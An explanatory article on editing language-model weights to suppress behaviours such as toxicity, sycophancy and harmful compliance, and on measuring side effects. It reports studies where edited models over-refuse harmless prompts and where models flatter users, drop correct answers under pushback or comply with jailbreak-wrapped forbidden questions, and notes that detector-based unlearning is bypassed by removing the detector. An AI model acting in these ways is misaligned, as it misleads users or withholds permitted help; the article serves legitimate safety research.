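# Editing a language model's weights to suppress a behaviour, and measuring what else it loses

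## What does it mean to suppress a behaviour by editing weights?

A large language model is a program that continues text using numbers set during training, called weights (or parameters). Training can also produce unwelcome behaviours. For example, a model may recite its training text word for word, agree with a user who is wrong, or give a harmful answer to anyone who asks for one. The usual remedy is more training. In a weight edit, researchers instead work out which weights the behaviour depends on and, without further training, set them to zero, shrink them or subtract a component from them. Other abilities usually depend on the same weights, so an edit that suppresses the target behaviour can also have side effects, which are unintended changes such as damage to another ability.

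Editing a model's weights requires access to them, so most of the evidence comes from openly published models of about 1 to 32 billion parameters. It may not carry over to the much larger models that companies keep on their own servers.

### Layers, neurons and the residual stream

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model for mathematics edited in *Scalpel and Brush* (Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues, 2026), has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens. It turns each token into a vector of 1,536 numbers and passes that vector through 28 layers. Each layer adds corrections to the vector, and the running total is called the residual stream. The model uses the total after the last layer to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then chooses the next token based on those probabilities.

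Each layer adds to the residual stream twice. Its attention part brings in information from other tokens, and its feed-forward layer, or MLP, then processes each token position separately. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the stream after a layer as the sum of the stream before it, the attention output and the MLP output.

In the Qwen model the feed-forward layer computes

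MLP(x) = W_down a(x), where a(x) = SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x).

Here x is the residual stream at one position, after a normalisation step. The matrices W_gate and W_up each turn the 1,536 numbers of x into 8,960 numbers. The function SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)) then acts on each number from W_gate. It leaves large positive values almost unchanged and takes large negative ones almost to zero. Between them is a shallow dip with a minimum of about −0.28 (*nGPT*, 2024). The sign ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and W_down turns the 8,960 products back into 1,536 numbers that can be added to the stream. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) introduced this three-matrix design, SwiGLU, to replace an older two-matrix design. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use it.

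Each of the 8,960 entries of a(x) is the activation of one neuron. Multiplying W_down by a(x) scales each column of W_down by the matching activation and adds up the results. Neuron i therefore contributes a_i(x) d_i, where d_i, the neuron's output vector, is column i of W_down. Only a_i(x) depends on the input. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) conjectured that a neuron's input weights match a pattern in the text and that its output vector represents the tokens that tend to follow that pattern.

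The Qwen model has 250,880 neurons across its 28 layers. Each neuron has a row in W_gate, a row in W_up and a column in W_down, for a total of 3 × 1,536 = 4,608 weights, or about 0.0003% of the model. The feed-forward layers hold three quarters of the model's 1.54 billion parameters.

### Turning a neuron down

Take a toy layer with two neurons and a stream of only two numbers. On some input the activations are 2 and 3, and the output vectors are (1, 0) and (0.5, 1). The layer adds

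2 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0.5, 1) = (3.5, 3).

Suppose the second neuron drives an unwanted behaviour, and multiply its activation by a scaling factor α of 0.2. The layer now adds

2 × (1, 0) + 0.6 × (0.5, 1) = (2.3, 0.6).

With α = 0 only the first neuron's (2, 0) would remain, and α = 1 would change nothing.

The arithmetic is the same if the 0.2 goes to the output vector instead: 3 × (0.1, 0.2) equals 0.6 × (0.5, 1). An editor therefore has no need to intercept the activation each time the model runs. It is enough to multiply one column of W_down by α, once, and save the file. The neuron's row in W_up would do just as well, because the activation is a product of two factors, SiLU of the gate number and the plain up number, and the second factor shrinks in step with its weights. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) gives the exact statement: multiply a neuron's up weights by c, divide its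 output vector by c, and its contribution stays the same on every input. A factor on one side is thus interchangeable with the same factor on the other. (Applying α on both sides gives α², which is an easy mistake to make. If the up projection has a bias term, the bias needs the factor too.)

The gate row behaves differently, because SiLU is not linear. If the gate number is 2, SiLU gives about 1.76, and a fifth of that is 0.35. Shrinking the gate weights to a fifth makes the gate number 0.4, for which SiLU gives 0.24, so the neuron's output drops further than intended. When the gate number is negative, the same edit can instead activate the neuron on inputs where it was practically off. SiLU(−6) is about −0.015, but with the gate weights at a fifth, the gate number becomes −1.2, and SiLU(−1.2) is about −0.28, nearly nineteen times as large.

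*Whispering Experts* (Suau, Delobelle and colleagues, 2024) also dampens neurons by an α between 0 and 1 and stores the result in the weights, but it defines a neuron as the output of a linear layer before any non-linearity, and it multiplies the weight row that produces that output. In networks that use ReLU, a simpler function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, multiplying by a positive factor before the non-linearity has the same effect as multiplying after it. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (Shirodkar, 2026) uses this symmetry in designing a training method. For gate rows in a SwiGLU model, the two operations have different effects, so an α of 0.5 may not mean the same thing in two studies. Dampening gives the same result in all versions only when α is 0, because SiLU(0) = 0. *Dissecting Language Models* (Pochinkov and Schoots, 2024) deletes a neuron by zeroing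 its input and output weights together.

### Fine-tuning, steering and factual editing

Fine-tuning also changes weights, but it does so by continuing the training. An optimisation procedure slightly adjusts many weights at once until the model imitates examples of the desired behaviour. The resulting change is diffuse. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) examined models before and after direct preference optimisation, a form of fine-tuning on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Setting the neurons most closely linked to toxic language (fewer than 0.05% of the total) to their post-training activations reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of the drop in toxicity, depending on the model, so most of the effect came from elsewhere. A neuron edit is therefore a different intervention, and there is no reason to expect it to reproduce the effects of fine-tuning with less computation.

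Steering leaves the weights alone and changes activations while the model runs, typically by adding a fixed vector to the residual stream. The model returns to its original behaviour when the vector is no longer added. Weight editing can work in a similar way, though. A neuron's output vector is a direction that the neuron adds to the stream whenever it is active, so Koltcov and colleagues point out that a changed output vector works like a steering vector with a condition attached. In one of their experiments, an AI agent with access to the Qwen model's weights used this method. It trained a detector on 85 neurons of the last layer and wrote a single direction into their output vectors, so that the model switched to a different way of typesetting formulas only where the choice arose.

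Factual editing also changes weights directly, but it aims to replace one fact with another. ROME, a method that Koltcov and colleagues describe in their review of the field, locates a fact in the feed-forward layers in the middle of the model and replaces it using a rank-one edit, which adds the product of one column and one row of numbers to a weight matrix. MEMIT extends this to thousands of facts. An editor who replaces a fact knows what the model should say afterwards, whereas an editor who wants a less flattering model has no single correct sentence to aim for. After the edit suppresses the chosen neurons, the output depends on the remaining ones.

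People accept that uncertainty mostly because editing takes little compute and data. Pochinkov and Schoots cite an estimate that several earlier ways of making a network unlearn something, including fine-tuning, took between 2% and 9% of the compute needed to retrain it, which is a lot for a large language model. They ran their own experiments, on models of up to about 7 billion parameters, on a single graphics card. To find the neurons that respond to toxic language, Suau and colleagues used 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic sentences, and they needed no examples of desired answers. The edit is also permanent in practice, because it is saved in the model file. It adds no computation when the model runs and requires no cooperation from whoever runs it.

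A more ambitious aim is to remove the ability behind a behaviour. Training on human feedback can suppress a behaviour while leaving the underlying knowledge in place, as Pochinkov and Schoots argue from the success of adversarial prompts. Removing the relevant neurons might remove the ability itself, but this needs to be tested case by case.

A small edit can still have a large effect. In another run of the Qwen experiment, the agent changed 64 output vectors, which contain 98,304 weights, or 0.0064% of the model. This raised the score for how closely the answers matched the reference notation from 0.461 to 0.590, on a scale from 0 to 1. When Koltcov and colleagues changed the same number of random columns in the same layers, the score stayed between 0.463 and 0.468. The effect therefore depended on which weights the agent changed and in what direction. The share of correct solutions did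 not rise, so the edit changed something narrower than the higher score might suggest.

### Why side effects are likely

A scaling factor applies on every input. In the toy layer, turning down the second neuron subtracts (1.2, 2.4) from the output whenever that neuron's activation is 3, whether the text is an insult or a recipe. This is what the editor wants if the neuron is active only on insults, but if the model also uses it for recipes, the edit damages them just as much.

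*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives a theoretical reason to expect such sharing. It describes very small networks trained to represent five features, meaning properties of the input, in only two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles to each other and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network represented all five, as the corners of a regular pentagon. Representing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. It causes some interference between features, but the interference is tolerable because rare features seldom occur together. One consequence of superposition is the polysemantic neuron, which responds to several unrelated things.

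The pentagon also shows how an edit affects features in superposition. If one corner points straight up and the vertical and horizontal axes each represent a neuron, switching off the vertical neuron erases the top feature completely, but it also shortens two of the other features to 95% of their length and the remaining two to 59%. No single neuron can be switched off to remove one feature without affecting the other four.

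It is less certain whether large models look like this. Elhage and colleagues said it was unclear how far their toy networks generalise, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still presents superposition as a hypothesis. Some recent evidence is also more favourable to neuron-level editing. In Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues found that roughly a hundred neurons are enough to control whether a verb agrees with its subject. Neurons explained that behaviour as compactly as the features extracted by sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks.

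In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched ten million prompts on the same model for groups of neurons that regularly work together. One group of six makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. Zeroing those six strongly disturbed the model's predictions. Zeroing the other 86,010 neurons in the same six layers, except for four that are active almost everywhere, left the predictions largely intact.

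So some behaviours do depend on only a handful of neurons, but it is less clear how many. Groups of at most 128 neurons accounted for a single layer's contribution on only 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. Most of the groups involved common phrases or the suppression of particular words. Shilov and colleagues do not treat the 10.3% as an upper limit, since their search can miss groups. Still, flattery and harmful advice are much broader behaviours than choosing a word after "an".

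The study also found a second obstacle, redundancy, which is the reverse of superposition in that several neurons support the same behaviour. Removing any one of the six "an" neurons changed almost nothing because the others compensated. Only removing several at once broke the behaviour. But another group, which copies names from earlier in the text, fails when it loses one particular member. When neurons are redundant, an editor has to switch off more of them, and each additional neuron raises the chance of damaging other behaviours.

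Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) measured the damage directly in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*. They had Llama-3.2-3B sort news items by topic and, for each topic, zeroed the 30% of units that responded most strongly to it. These units are coordinates of a late layer's output vector, not hidden units of a feed-forward layer, and zeroing 30% of them is a very heavy intervention. Accuracy fell by 93 percentage points on the target topic and by 66 points on the other topics, which the intervention should have spared.

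Haider and colleagues then zeroed a unit only when its activation was in the range typical of the target topic. Performance on the target topic fell as much as before, and the loss on the other topics shrank to 48 points. But this method must check each activation as the model runs, which a constant factor stored in the weights cannot do. Zeroing units regardless of their activation, which a constant factor can reproduce, raised the model's perplexity (its error in predicting ordinary text) from 7.0 to 12.8. Its score on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 0.53 to 0.51.

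## How are neurons chosen and switched off?

An editor who zeroes the neurons that respond most strongly to insults will also remove neurons that respond strongly to everything. Selective pruning, which Pochinkov and Schoots introduced to remove whole skills from language models, is designed to avoid this by comparing how active neurons are on two collections of text. The target set contains examples of the skill or behaviour to suppress, and the preservation set contains examples of what the model should still do. In their main experiment, the target set was program code and the preservation set was the Pile, a large collection of general text, minus most of its code. The method first removes neurons that are much more active on code than on general text.

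### Scoring and removing neurons

The procedure starts by running both sets through the model and recording the activation of every neuron. Pochinkov and Schoots used a sample of 100,000 next-token predictions, since larger samples made the pruning more precise but also slower. They tried four measures of how important a neuron is to a set of text:

- the share of tokens on which its activation is positive
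- the mean of the activation's absolute value
- the root mean square, which is the square root of the average squared activation
- the standard deviation, which is how much the activation varies around its own mean

Most activations are at or near zero on most inputs, so the first three measures use departure from zero as a sign that a neuron is contributing something. The standard deviation measures variation instead, because a constant output carries no information about the input. For a neuron with activations of 0, 1.2, 0 and 2.4 on four tokens, the four measures are 0.5, 0.9, 1.34 and 0.99. The choice of measure made little difference in some models but a large difference in others. The mean absolute value was the most reliable, and the main results use it.

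The score of a neuron is

Score = Importance(target set) / (Importance(preservation set) + ε),

where ε is a small positive number that prevents division by zero. Here are three invented neurons, with the mean absolute activation as the measure of importance:

| Neuron | Importance on code | Importance on general text | Score with ε close to 0 | Score with ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9.0 | 8.2 |
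| B | 3.0 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| C | 0.04 | 0.002 | 20.0 | 3.3 |

Neuron B is the most active of the three on code, but it scores lowest because it is almost as active on everything else. Neuron C barely fires, so removing it would change almost nothing, yet it ranks first when ε is tiny. With ε = 0.01, it falls behind neuron A. So ε also determines how much weight the ranking gives to neurons that barely fire.

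The score does not take into account the neuron's output vector, so a neuron can score highly even if its output vector is too short to matter. It also does not take into account the direction of the neuron's effect. A neuron that is active on harmful requests may be helping the model to answer them or to refuse them.

After scoring, the editor removes the 2% of feed-forward neurons with the highest scores by setting their input weights, biases and output weights to zero. The editor then runs both sets through the edited model, computes new scores and removes another 2%. Fifty steps would remove every neuron, so the editor has to decide when to stop, for example when accuracy on the preservation set has fallen by a set amount.

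The scores are recomputed because other neurons can take over the function of those removed, as with the six redundant "an" neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. In practice the benefit was modest. When Pochinkov and Schoots scored the neurons of OPT-1.3B only once and removed the selected neurons together, the results were at first slightly better than with repeated scoring, though the difference was close to the statistical error. With single scoring, however, removing more neurons eventually made the model better at code again.

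### What selective pruning costs

Pochinkov and Schoots measured how often OPT-6.7B, an open model from Meta and one of the largest in the main experiment, predicted the next token correctly. When it had lost about 5% of its accuracy on general text, it had lost about 35% on code. When it had lost 20% on general text, it had lost about 80% on code. Its perplexity on code had risen 64-fold when its perplexity on general text had doubled.

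The pruning was clearly selective, but removing most of the coding skill also badly damaged the model, which lost a fifth of its accuracy on ordinary text. Similar skills were harder to separate. Removing Python while keeping other programming languages worked less well than removing code while keeping general text.

An editor can also prune units in attention layers. Pochinkov and Schoots compared these with feed-forward neurons by measuring the largest gap, at any point in the fifty steps, between the accuracy lost on code and the accuracy lost on general text. In OPT-1.3B the gap was 59.6 percentage points for feed-forward neurons and 28.4 for attention neurons. It was also larger for feed-forward neurons in Galactica-1.3B (52.4 against 41.7) and RoBERTa-355M (58.3 against 41.5). In Pythia-1.4B the gaps were nearly equal (46.2 against 46.6).

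Pochinkov and Schoots suggest that dropout explains the exception. Dropout is a training technique that randomly switches off units so that the network cannot rely on any one of them. Of the four models, only Pythia was trained without it. This explanation is a guess, because the models also differ in other ways and four are too few to confirm it. They had also expected the opposite result, since dropout should encourage redundancy and so make skills harder to separate.

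The method also reduced toxic language. Removing 6.5% of the attention neurons from GPT-2 Large cut the share of toxic comments in 1,000 generated samples from 3.5% to 0.3% and raised perplexity from 18.0 to 18.5. An earlier fine-tuning method had reduced the share from 4.8% to 0.8% with the same increase in perplexity, so pruning was at least competitive. Removing 0.5% of the feed-forward neurons and 0.5% of the attention neurons from Llama-2-7B in one step cut the toxic share from 1.5% to zero and lowered the MMLU score from 33.6 to 33.0.

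The edit appears to cause little other loss, although neither number could have fallen far. A toxic share of 1.5% is only 15 comments in a thousand, and guessing on a four-option test scores about 25%.

### Shifting a neuron's activation

Deleting a neuron to suppress one behaviour also removes everything else the neuron does. In *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, Li, Sun and Weng (2025) examined two neurons in Gemma-2b-it, a small open model from Google. Both were strongly active on programming keywords, but they also responded to numbers. The paper's method, Neuron Adjust, keeps such neurons and changes their values only when those values look typical of the target skill.

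In models with gated feed-forward layers, the method works on each neuron's gate number, which is the input to SiLU or a similar function. The editor runs the target set and the preservation set through the model and records the mean and standard deviation of each neuron's gate number on the target set (μ_t, σ_t) and on the preservation set (μ_p, σ_p). The method treats both distributions as normal. It then selects the neurons whose mean on the target set is furthest above their mean on the preservation set. Li and colleagues tried selecting 0.5%, 1.5% and 3% of all neurons.

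When the model runs, Neuron Adjust compares the heights of the two curves at the current gate number v. If the preservation curve is higher, v stays as it is. If the target curve is higher, the method replaces v with

v′ = μ_p − σ_p (v − μ_t) / σ_t

with a probability equal to the target curve's share of the two heights added together.

Suppose that μ_t is 2, μ_p is 0 and both standard deviations are 1. At v = 3, the height of the target curve is 0.242 and that of the preservation curve is 0.004, so the value is replaced about 98% of the time. Since 3 is one standard deviation above the target mean, the new value is one standard deviation below the preservation mean, or −1. SiLU(3) is 2.86 and SiLU(−1) is −0.27, so the neuron goes from strongly active to almost off. Without the minus sign, the new value would have been +1. Li and colleagues added this reversal as a penalty that grows with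 v. At v = 0.5, the preservation curve is higher, so the neuron keeps its value.

Because the change depends on the current value, Neuron Adjust is a form of steering and needs extra code whenever the model runs.

Li and colleagues tested it on four models of 2 to 70 billion parameters, using grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and short Python tasks (MBPP) as the two skills. Adjusting more neurons led to more forgetting, with little effect on MMLU. Selective pruning removed mathematics and kept Python. But when it was used to remove Python and keep mathematics, the models produced nonsense after losing only 0.01% of their neurons, or about 46 of roughly 459,000 in Llama-3-8B.

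Li and colleagues think this happens because mathematics and code share neurons. But shared neurons would explain a loss of mathematics better than they explain nonsensical output. The 0.01% may also have included a few neurons that the model needs for everything, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

The comparison has other weak points. Li and colleagues ran each experiment three times and reported the best result, which favours methods whose results vary. Using Neuron Adjust to remove German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic from Llama-3-8B also caused a significant loss in at least one other language. Their most successful method, Key Space Detection, leaves the skill in the weights. It checks whether the activations fall in a region typical of the target skill and, if they do, replaces the answer with an error message. Anyone who runs the model without the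 detector gets the skill back.

### Do better scores find more important neurons?

Selective pruning and Neuron Adjust choose neurons by their activity. Attribution methods instead estimate how much each part of the model contributed to a particular output. Anyone editing a model has to choose between these two approaches, whether the behaviour is refusal, hallucination or something else, and whether they edit single weights or whole neurons.

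*Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) compared seven ways of ranking components by zeroing the components each ranking selected. Two are attribution methods. Integrated gradients measures how sensitive the output is to a component at several points between a neutral starting value and the actual one, and adds up the results. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards from the output, dividing it layer by layer among the components that produced it. A third ranking combines these two. Three simpler rankings use the mean activation, the size of the weights, or the size of the weights multiplied by the typical size of their inputs (Wanda). The seventh ranking is random.

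The study zeroes rows of weight matrices in both attention and feed-forward layers. Zeroing a row of W_gate or W_up switches off one neuron, but zeroing a row of W_down removes one of the numbers that the whole layer adds to the residual stream.

A good ranking should put the rows that the model can do without at the bottom. Eswar and colleagues therefore removed the bottom 30% and measured perplexity, then did the same with the top 30% of an intact copy. They also checked how similar each ranking was when they computed it from 8 texts and from 128. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were:

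| Ranking | Rank correlation, 8 against 128 texts | Perplexity without the bottom 30% | Perplexity without the top 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 139,874 | 930,749 |
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 360,083 | 976,078 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 97.8 | 1,400,000 |
| LRP | 0.913 | 830 | 8,320,000 |
| Both attribution methods combined | 0.945 | 66.1 | 1,540,000 |

Attribution was far better at finding dispensable rows. The table also shows that a stable ranking can still be wrong. Wanda produced nearly the same order from 8 texts as from 128, but the model needed the rows that Wanda ranked lowest. The last column is less informative because removing the top 30% destroyed the model under every ranking.

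Even the best of these edited models performed poorly. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 39% on eight standard tasks with the combined ranking, and about 28%, roughly the score expected from guessing, with the simpler rankings.

Part of the advantage came from choosing the right layers. As a control, Eswar and colleagues removed the same number of rows from each layer as an attribution method had, but picked the rows at random. Random selection raised perplexity from 98 to 1,301 for integrated gradients, so the choice of rows mattered there, but lowered it from 830 to 459 for LRP. On this test, LRP's benefit seems to have come from sparing certain layers, and its choice of rows within each layer was worse than chance.

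Finding the rows behind a particular behaviour is harder. Eswar and colleagues tried to make models refuse harmful requests by removing the rows that made them comply. They used 64 matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. For each prompt, they compared the model's scores for words that open a refusal, such as "Unfortunately", with its scores for words that open a compliant answer, such as "Sure". They then used attribution to estimate how much each row pushed the model towards compliance. Rows scored higher if they did this more on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, and a penalty lowered the scores of rows that matter for ordinary text. The method resembles selective pruning, but its score uses a difference instead of a ratio and accounts for the direction of a row's effect.

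Before the edit, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 49% of the harmful prompts about hate and 2% of those about legal matters. After Eswar and colleagues zeroed rows chosen by attribution, it refused 82% to 95% of the harmful prompts about hate and crime, and at most 8% of the matching harmless ones. The choice of rows clearly mattered this time. When they zeroed random rows in the same layers, the model refused 27% of the harmful prompts about hate and 26% of those about crime, compared with 81% and 93% when they zeroed the rows LRP had picked in the same run.

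Ranking by mean activation had the opposite of the intended effect. Refusals on hate fell from 49% to 12%, apparently because the most active rows included some that the model needs to refuse. The study did not test selective pruning's ratio, which compares two sets, so this result does not directly apply to it. But the ratio doesn't account for direction either, so it could fail in the same way.

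These refusal rates are somewhat inflated because they are the best of 36 combinations of settings. Neighbouring settings gave rates within about 10 to 20 percentage points of them. The same classifier also judged all the answers, and it is sensitive to typical refusal phrases, which the edit was designed to produce. However, refusal rates were also high on a separate benchmark (76% to 98% for hate and crime), which makes it less likely that the model had only learned to open its answers differently.

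The edits also had large side effects. Edits for hate and crime lowered GSM8K accuracy by 22 to 34 percentage points. Refusals of harmless prompts written to look dangerous rose from 30% to between 57% and 88%. Medical and legal requests required much larger edits, and when these reached about 10% of all rows, GSM8K accuracy fell to zero and MMLU fell by about 45 points. Attribution found rows that control refusal, but the model also used those rows, or others removed with them, for arithmetic.

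Neither method was best for every model. Integrated gradients did better in nine of ten comparisons on the two smallest Llama models, and the two methods split the comparisons evenly on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Of all the rows that either method placed in its top 1%, only 3% to 6% were on both lists, yet both edits produced refusals. So a successful edit does not show that the editor has found the one set of neurons responsible for a behaviour, and many other sets might have worked.

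### Critical neurons and super weights

Pochinkov and Schoots removed 0.5% of the feed-forward neurons from Llama-2-7B with hardly any loss in performance. When they removed another 0.5%, the MMLU score fell to 0% and perplexity rose above 100,000. Guessing would have scored about 25%, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers. The share of clearly toxic comments stayed at zero throughout, so someone measuring only toxicity would have judged the edit a success. Pruning attention neurons did not cause this collapse. Pochinkov and Schoots suspected that the second step had removed a few "critical neurons".

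In an extreme case, *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that zeroing one well-chosen weight out of billions can increase a model's perplexity by three orders of magnitude and reduce its accuracy to the level of guessing. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) repeated the experiment on five models, and perplexity rose sharply in all of them. In OLMo-7B it rose from 9.59 to 42,024, but accuracy on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice science test, fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. Such a test only requires a model to rank the right option above the others, which it may still be able to do when it can no longer write a sentence.

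An editor cannot find super weights by size alone. In the same replication study, zeroing weights chosen by size in five further models had no measurable effect. Mixture-of-experts models, which divide their feed-forward layers into many separate "experts" and use only a few for each token, have a similar weakness at the level of whole experts. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* identifies a very small group of experts that are pivotal to the model's computation.

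*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most systematic search for critical neurons, covering 21 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. It uses "neuron" broadly, for any single value that a component of the model computes. Qin, Yu and colleagues added random noise 100 times to the input vectors of a 30-token text and ranked the neurons by how much their activations changed. Then they zeroed more and more neurons, starting from the top of the list, until perplexity had increased at least tenfold.

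Zeroing between 3 and 45 neurons, depending on the model, was enough to increase perplexity sharply. In Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, zeroing three neurons increased perplexity on Wikipedia text from about 10 to 22,400. In Gemma-7B, zeroing three increased it from about 10 to more than 10²¹. The smallest increase was in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, where zeroing 45 neurons increased it from 7.4 to 101. Most of the critical neurons were outputs of W_down in the first or last layers. For each model, the search found the same neurons with any text longer than about ten tokens.

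Three models of 70 to 72 billion parameters scored zero on seven benchmarks after the edit. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct answered every simple question with a string of backslashes. These zeros show that the models could no longer write, but not which knowledge they lost. The scoring for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, accepted only answers phrased in one exact way, and the code benchmark checked only whether an answer contained something that looked like code.

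The damage comes suddenly. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, for example, has four critical neurons and an initial perplexity of 17.9. Zeroing any one of them left perplexity below 18.5, and zeroing any three left it below 25, but zeroing all four raised it to about 1.6 million. An editor who removes neurons one at a time and checks the model after each step would therefore get very little warning.

Zeroing ordinary hidden neurons in the feed-forward layers did less damage. In the same small Llama model, zeroing the ten most sensitive outputs of the W_up and W_gate part increased perplexity from 17.9 to 73.6. Qin and colleagues describe the damage from zeroing such neurons as mild, which is true compared with a perplexity of a million, but an increase this large is serious for an edit of ten neurons.

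Switching off randomly chosen neurons can also damage a model. When Qin and colleagues zeroed 1,000 randomly chosen outputs of W_up, perplexity averaged 113 over 100 trials, with a standard deviation of 191. Such a large spread means that a minority of the trials did most of the damage, presumably because they zeroed important outputs. A random control based on one or two draws could therefore make an edit look much better or much worse than it is.

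The critical neurons stay in the same place when a model is trained further. Zeroing the three from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct also wrecked the base version of that model, and zeroing the seven from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrecked two other 70-billion-parameter Llama models. So someone editing these models could find the critical neurons once for each family and exclude them from every later edit.

Turning critical neurons down is much safer than switching them off, up to a point. Qin and colleagues multiplied the activations of all the critical neurons in two models by different scaling factors and measured perplexity:

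| Scaling factor | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.54 | 7.97 |
| 0.8 | 5.52 | 7.90 |
| 0.5 | 6.09 | 9.91 |
| 0.3 | 2,194 | 11,940 |
| 0 | 3,850,230 | 21,948 |
| −1 | 25.8 | 126 |

Reversing the sign of the activations did far less harm than removing them, which suggests that their size matters more than their sign. This would fit with what Pochinkov and Schoots suspected, that very large activations interact with the normalisation steps between layers. Those steps rescale the residual stream according to its overall size, so one huge value affects all the others, whatever its sign. But when Qin and colleagues removed normalisation from the small Llama model, one layer at a time, the collapse still happened, and its cause remains unclear.

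Both models still worked almost normally at a factor of α = 0.5 but had collapsed at 0.3. If an edit includes critical neurons, a successful test at α = 0.5 is therefore no evidence that a slightly stronger edit will be safe.

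## Does turning down neurons linked to a behaviour change that behaviour?

A scaling factor that leaves the model working is only useful if it also reduces the unwanted behaviour. The usual ways of choosing neurons don't guarantee this, because they look for neurons whose activity correlates with the behaviour. Such neurons are predictive, meaning their activations can be used to predict the behaviour better than chance. A neuron is causal if changing its activation changes the behaviour, and a neuron can easily be predictive without being causal. For example, language models are less accurate about obscure people than about famous ones, so a neuron that responds to obscure names would predict wrong answers quite well, but switching it off would not give the model the missing facts.

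The clearest dispute over this difference concerns hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported that fewer than 0.1% of a model's feed-forward neurons predict hallucinations, and that scaling those neurons changes how readily the model goes along with its user. Two studies from 2026 confirmed that such neurons predict wrong answers, but found that changing them had little or no effect on how many wrong answers the model gives.

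### Finding neurons that predict false answers

Gao and colleagues asked each model general-knowledge questions from the TriviaQA dataset, repeating each question ten times with some randomness in the model's choice of words. They kept 1,000 questions that the model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly, never declining to answer. This removed questions that the model got right or wrong by chance. OpenAI's GPT-4o then marked the tokens in each response that carried the answer rather than filler such as "The answer is".

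The next step was to measure how much each neuron contributes to the output of its layer. Neuron j adds a_j d_j, its activation times its output vector. The measure, called CETT, is

CETT_j = ‖a_j d_j‖ / ‖MLP(x)‖,

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. Take the toy layer again, with activations of 2 and 3 and output vectors (1, 0) and (0.5, 1). The layer adds (3.5, 3), which has a length of 4.61. The second neuron contributes (1.5, 3), which has a length of 3.35, so its CETT is 3.35 / 4.61 = 0.73. The first neuron's CETT is 0.43. The values need not add up to 1, because the contributions point in different directions. Unlike the score in selective pruning, CETT takes the length of the output vector into account, but it ignores which way the vector points.

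Gao and colleagues averaged each neuron's CETT over the answer tokens and, separately, over the rest of the response. They then trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier, to distinguish the answer tokens of false answers from the answer tokens of true answers and from the rest of both kinds of response. They included the true answers to avoid selecting neurons that are active whenever the model states a fact, and the rest of the responses to avoid selecting neurons that deal with ordinary grammar.

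The classifier gives each neuron a weight θ_j and estimates the probability of a hallucination as σ(Σ θ_j x_j), where x_j is the neuron's average CETT and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Training minimises

−log(probability of the correct labels) + λ Σ |θ_j|.

The second term is an L1 penalty, which adds λ for every unit of weight. If a neuron improves the prediction by less than the penalty on its weight, that weight ends up at exactly zero, so a larger λ leaves fewer neurons with nonzero weights. The H-Neurons are those with positive weights. Llama-3.1-8B had about nine, or 0.02 per thousand neurons. Mistral-7B had the highest share, at 0.35 per thousand.

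Gao and colleagues tested the classifiers on equal numbers of true and false answers, so guessing would score 50%. On TriviaQA, classifiers using H-Neurons scored 70% to 84% in six models of 4 to 70 billion parameters, while classifiers using the same number of random neurons scored 56% to 68%. The advantage mostly carried over to biomedical questions and to questions about things that do not exist, such as an invented medicine. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B on questions about invented things, where H-Neurons scored 43% and random neurons 51%. The classifiers also worked on the base versions of the models, so the link with false answers seems to arise before a model learns to follow instructions.

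### Scaling the neurons from 0 to 3

Gao and colleagues then multiplied the activations of the H-Neurons by a scaling factor α between 0 and 3. They suspected that these neurons drive over-compliance, a tendency to satisfy the user at the expense of truth or safety, and measured four forms of it:

- how often the model answers a question with a false premise, for example about the feathers of cats, without correcting it
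- how often it adopts false information from the prompt
- how often it swaps a correct answer for a wrong one after the user writes "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"
- how often it gives a harmful answer to one of 390 forbidden questions, each combined with text meant to get around its safety training

All four rates generally rose with α. The average slope was about 3.03 for the three smaller models and 2.40 for the three larger ones. If these are percentage points per unit of α, as seems likely, switching the H-Neurons off lowered over-compliance by only about 3 points on average. Two thirds of the tested range of α amplified the neurons rather than suppressing them. Some models became less compliant on false premises and forbidden questions at intermediate values of α, and the rate at which Gemma-3-4B abandoned correct answers first rose with α and then fell.

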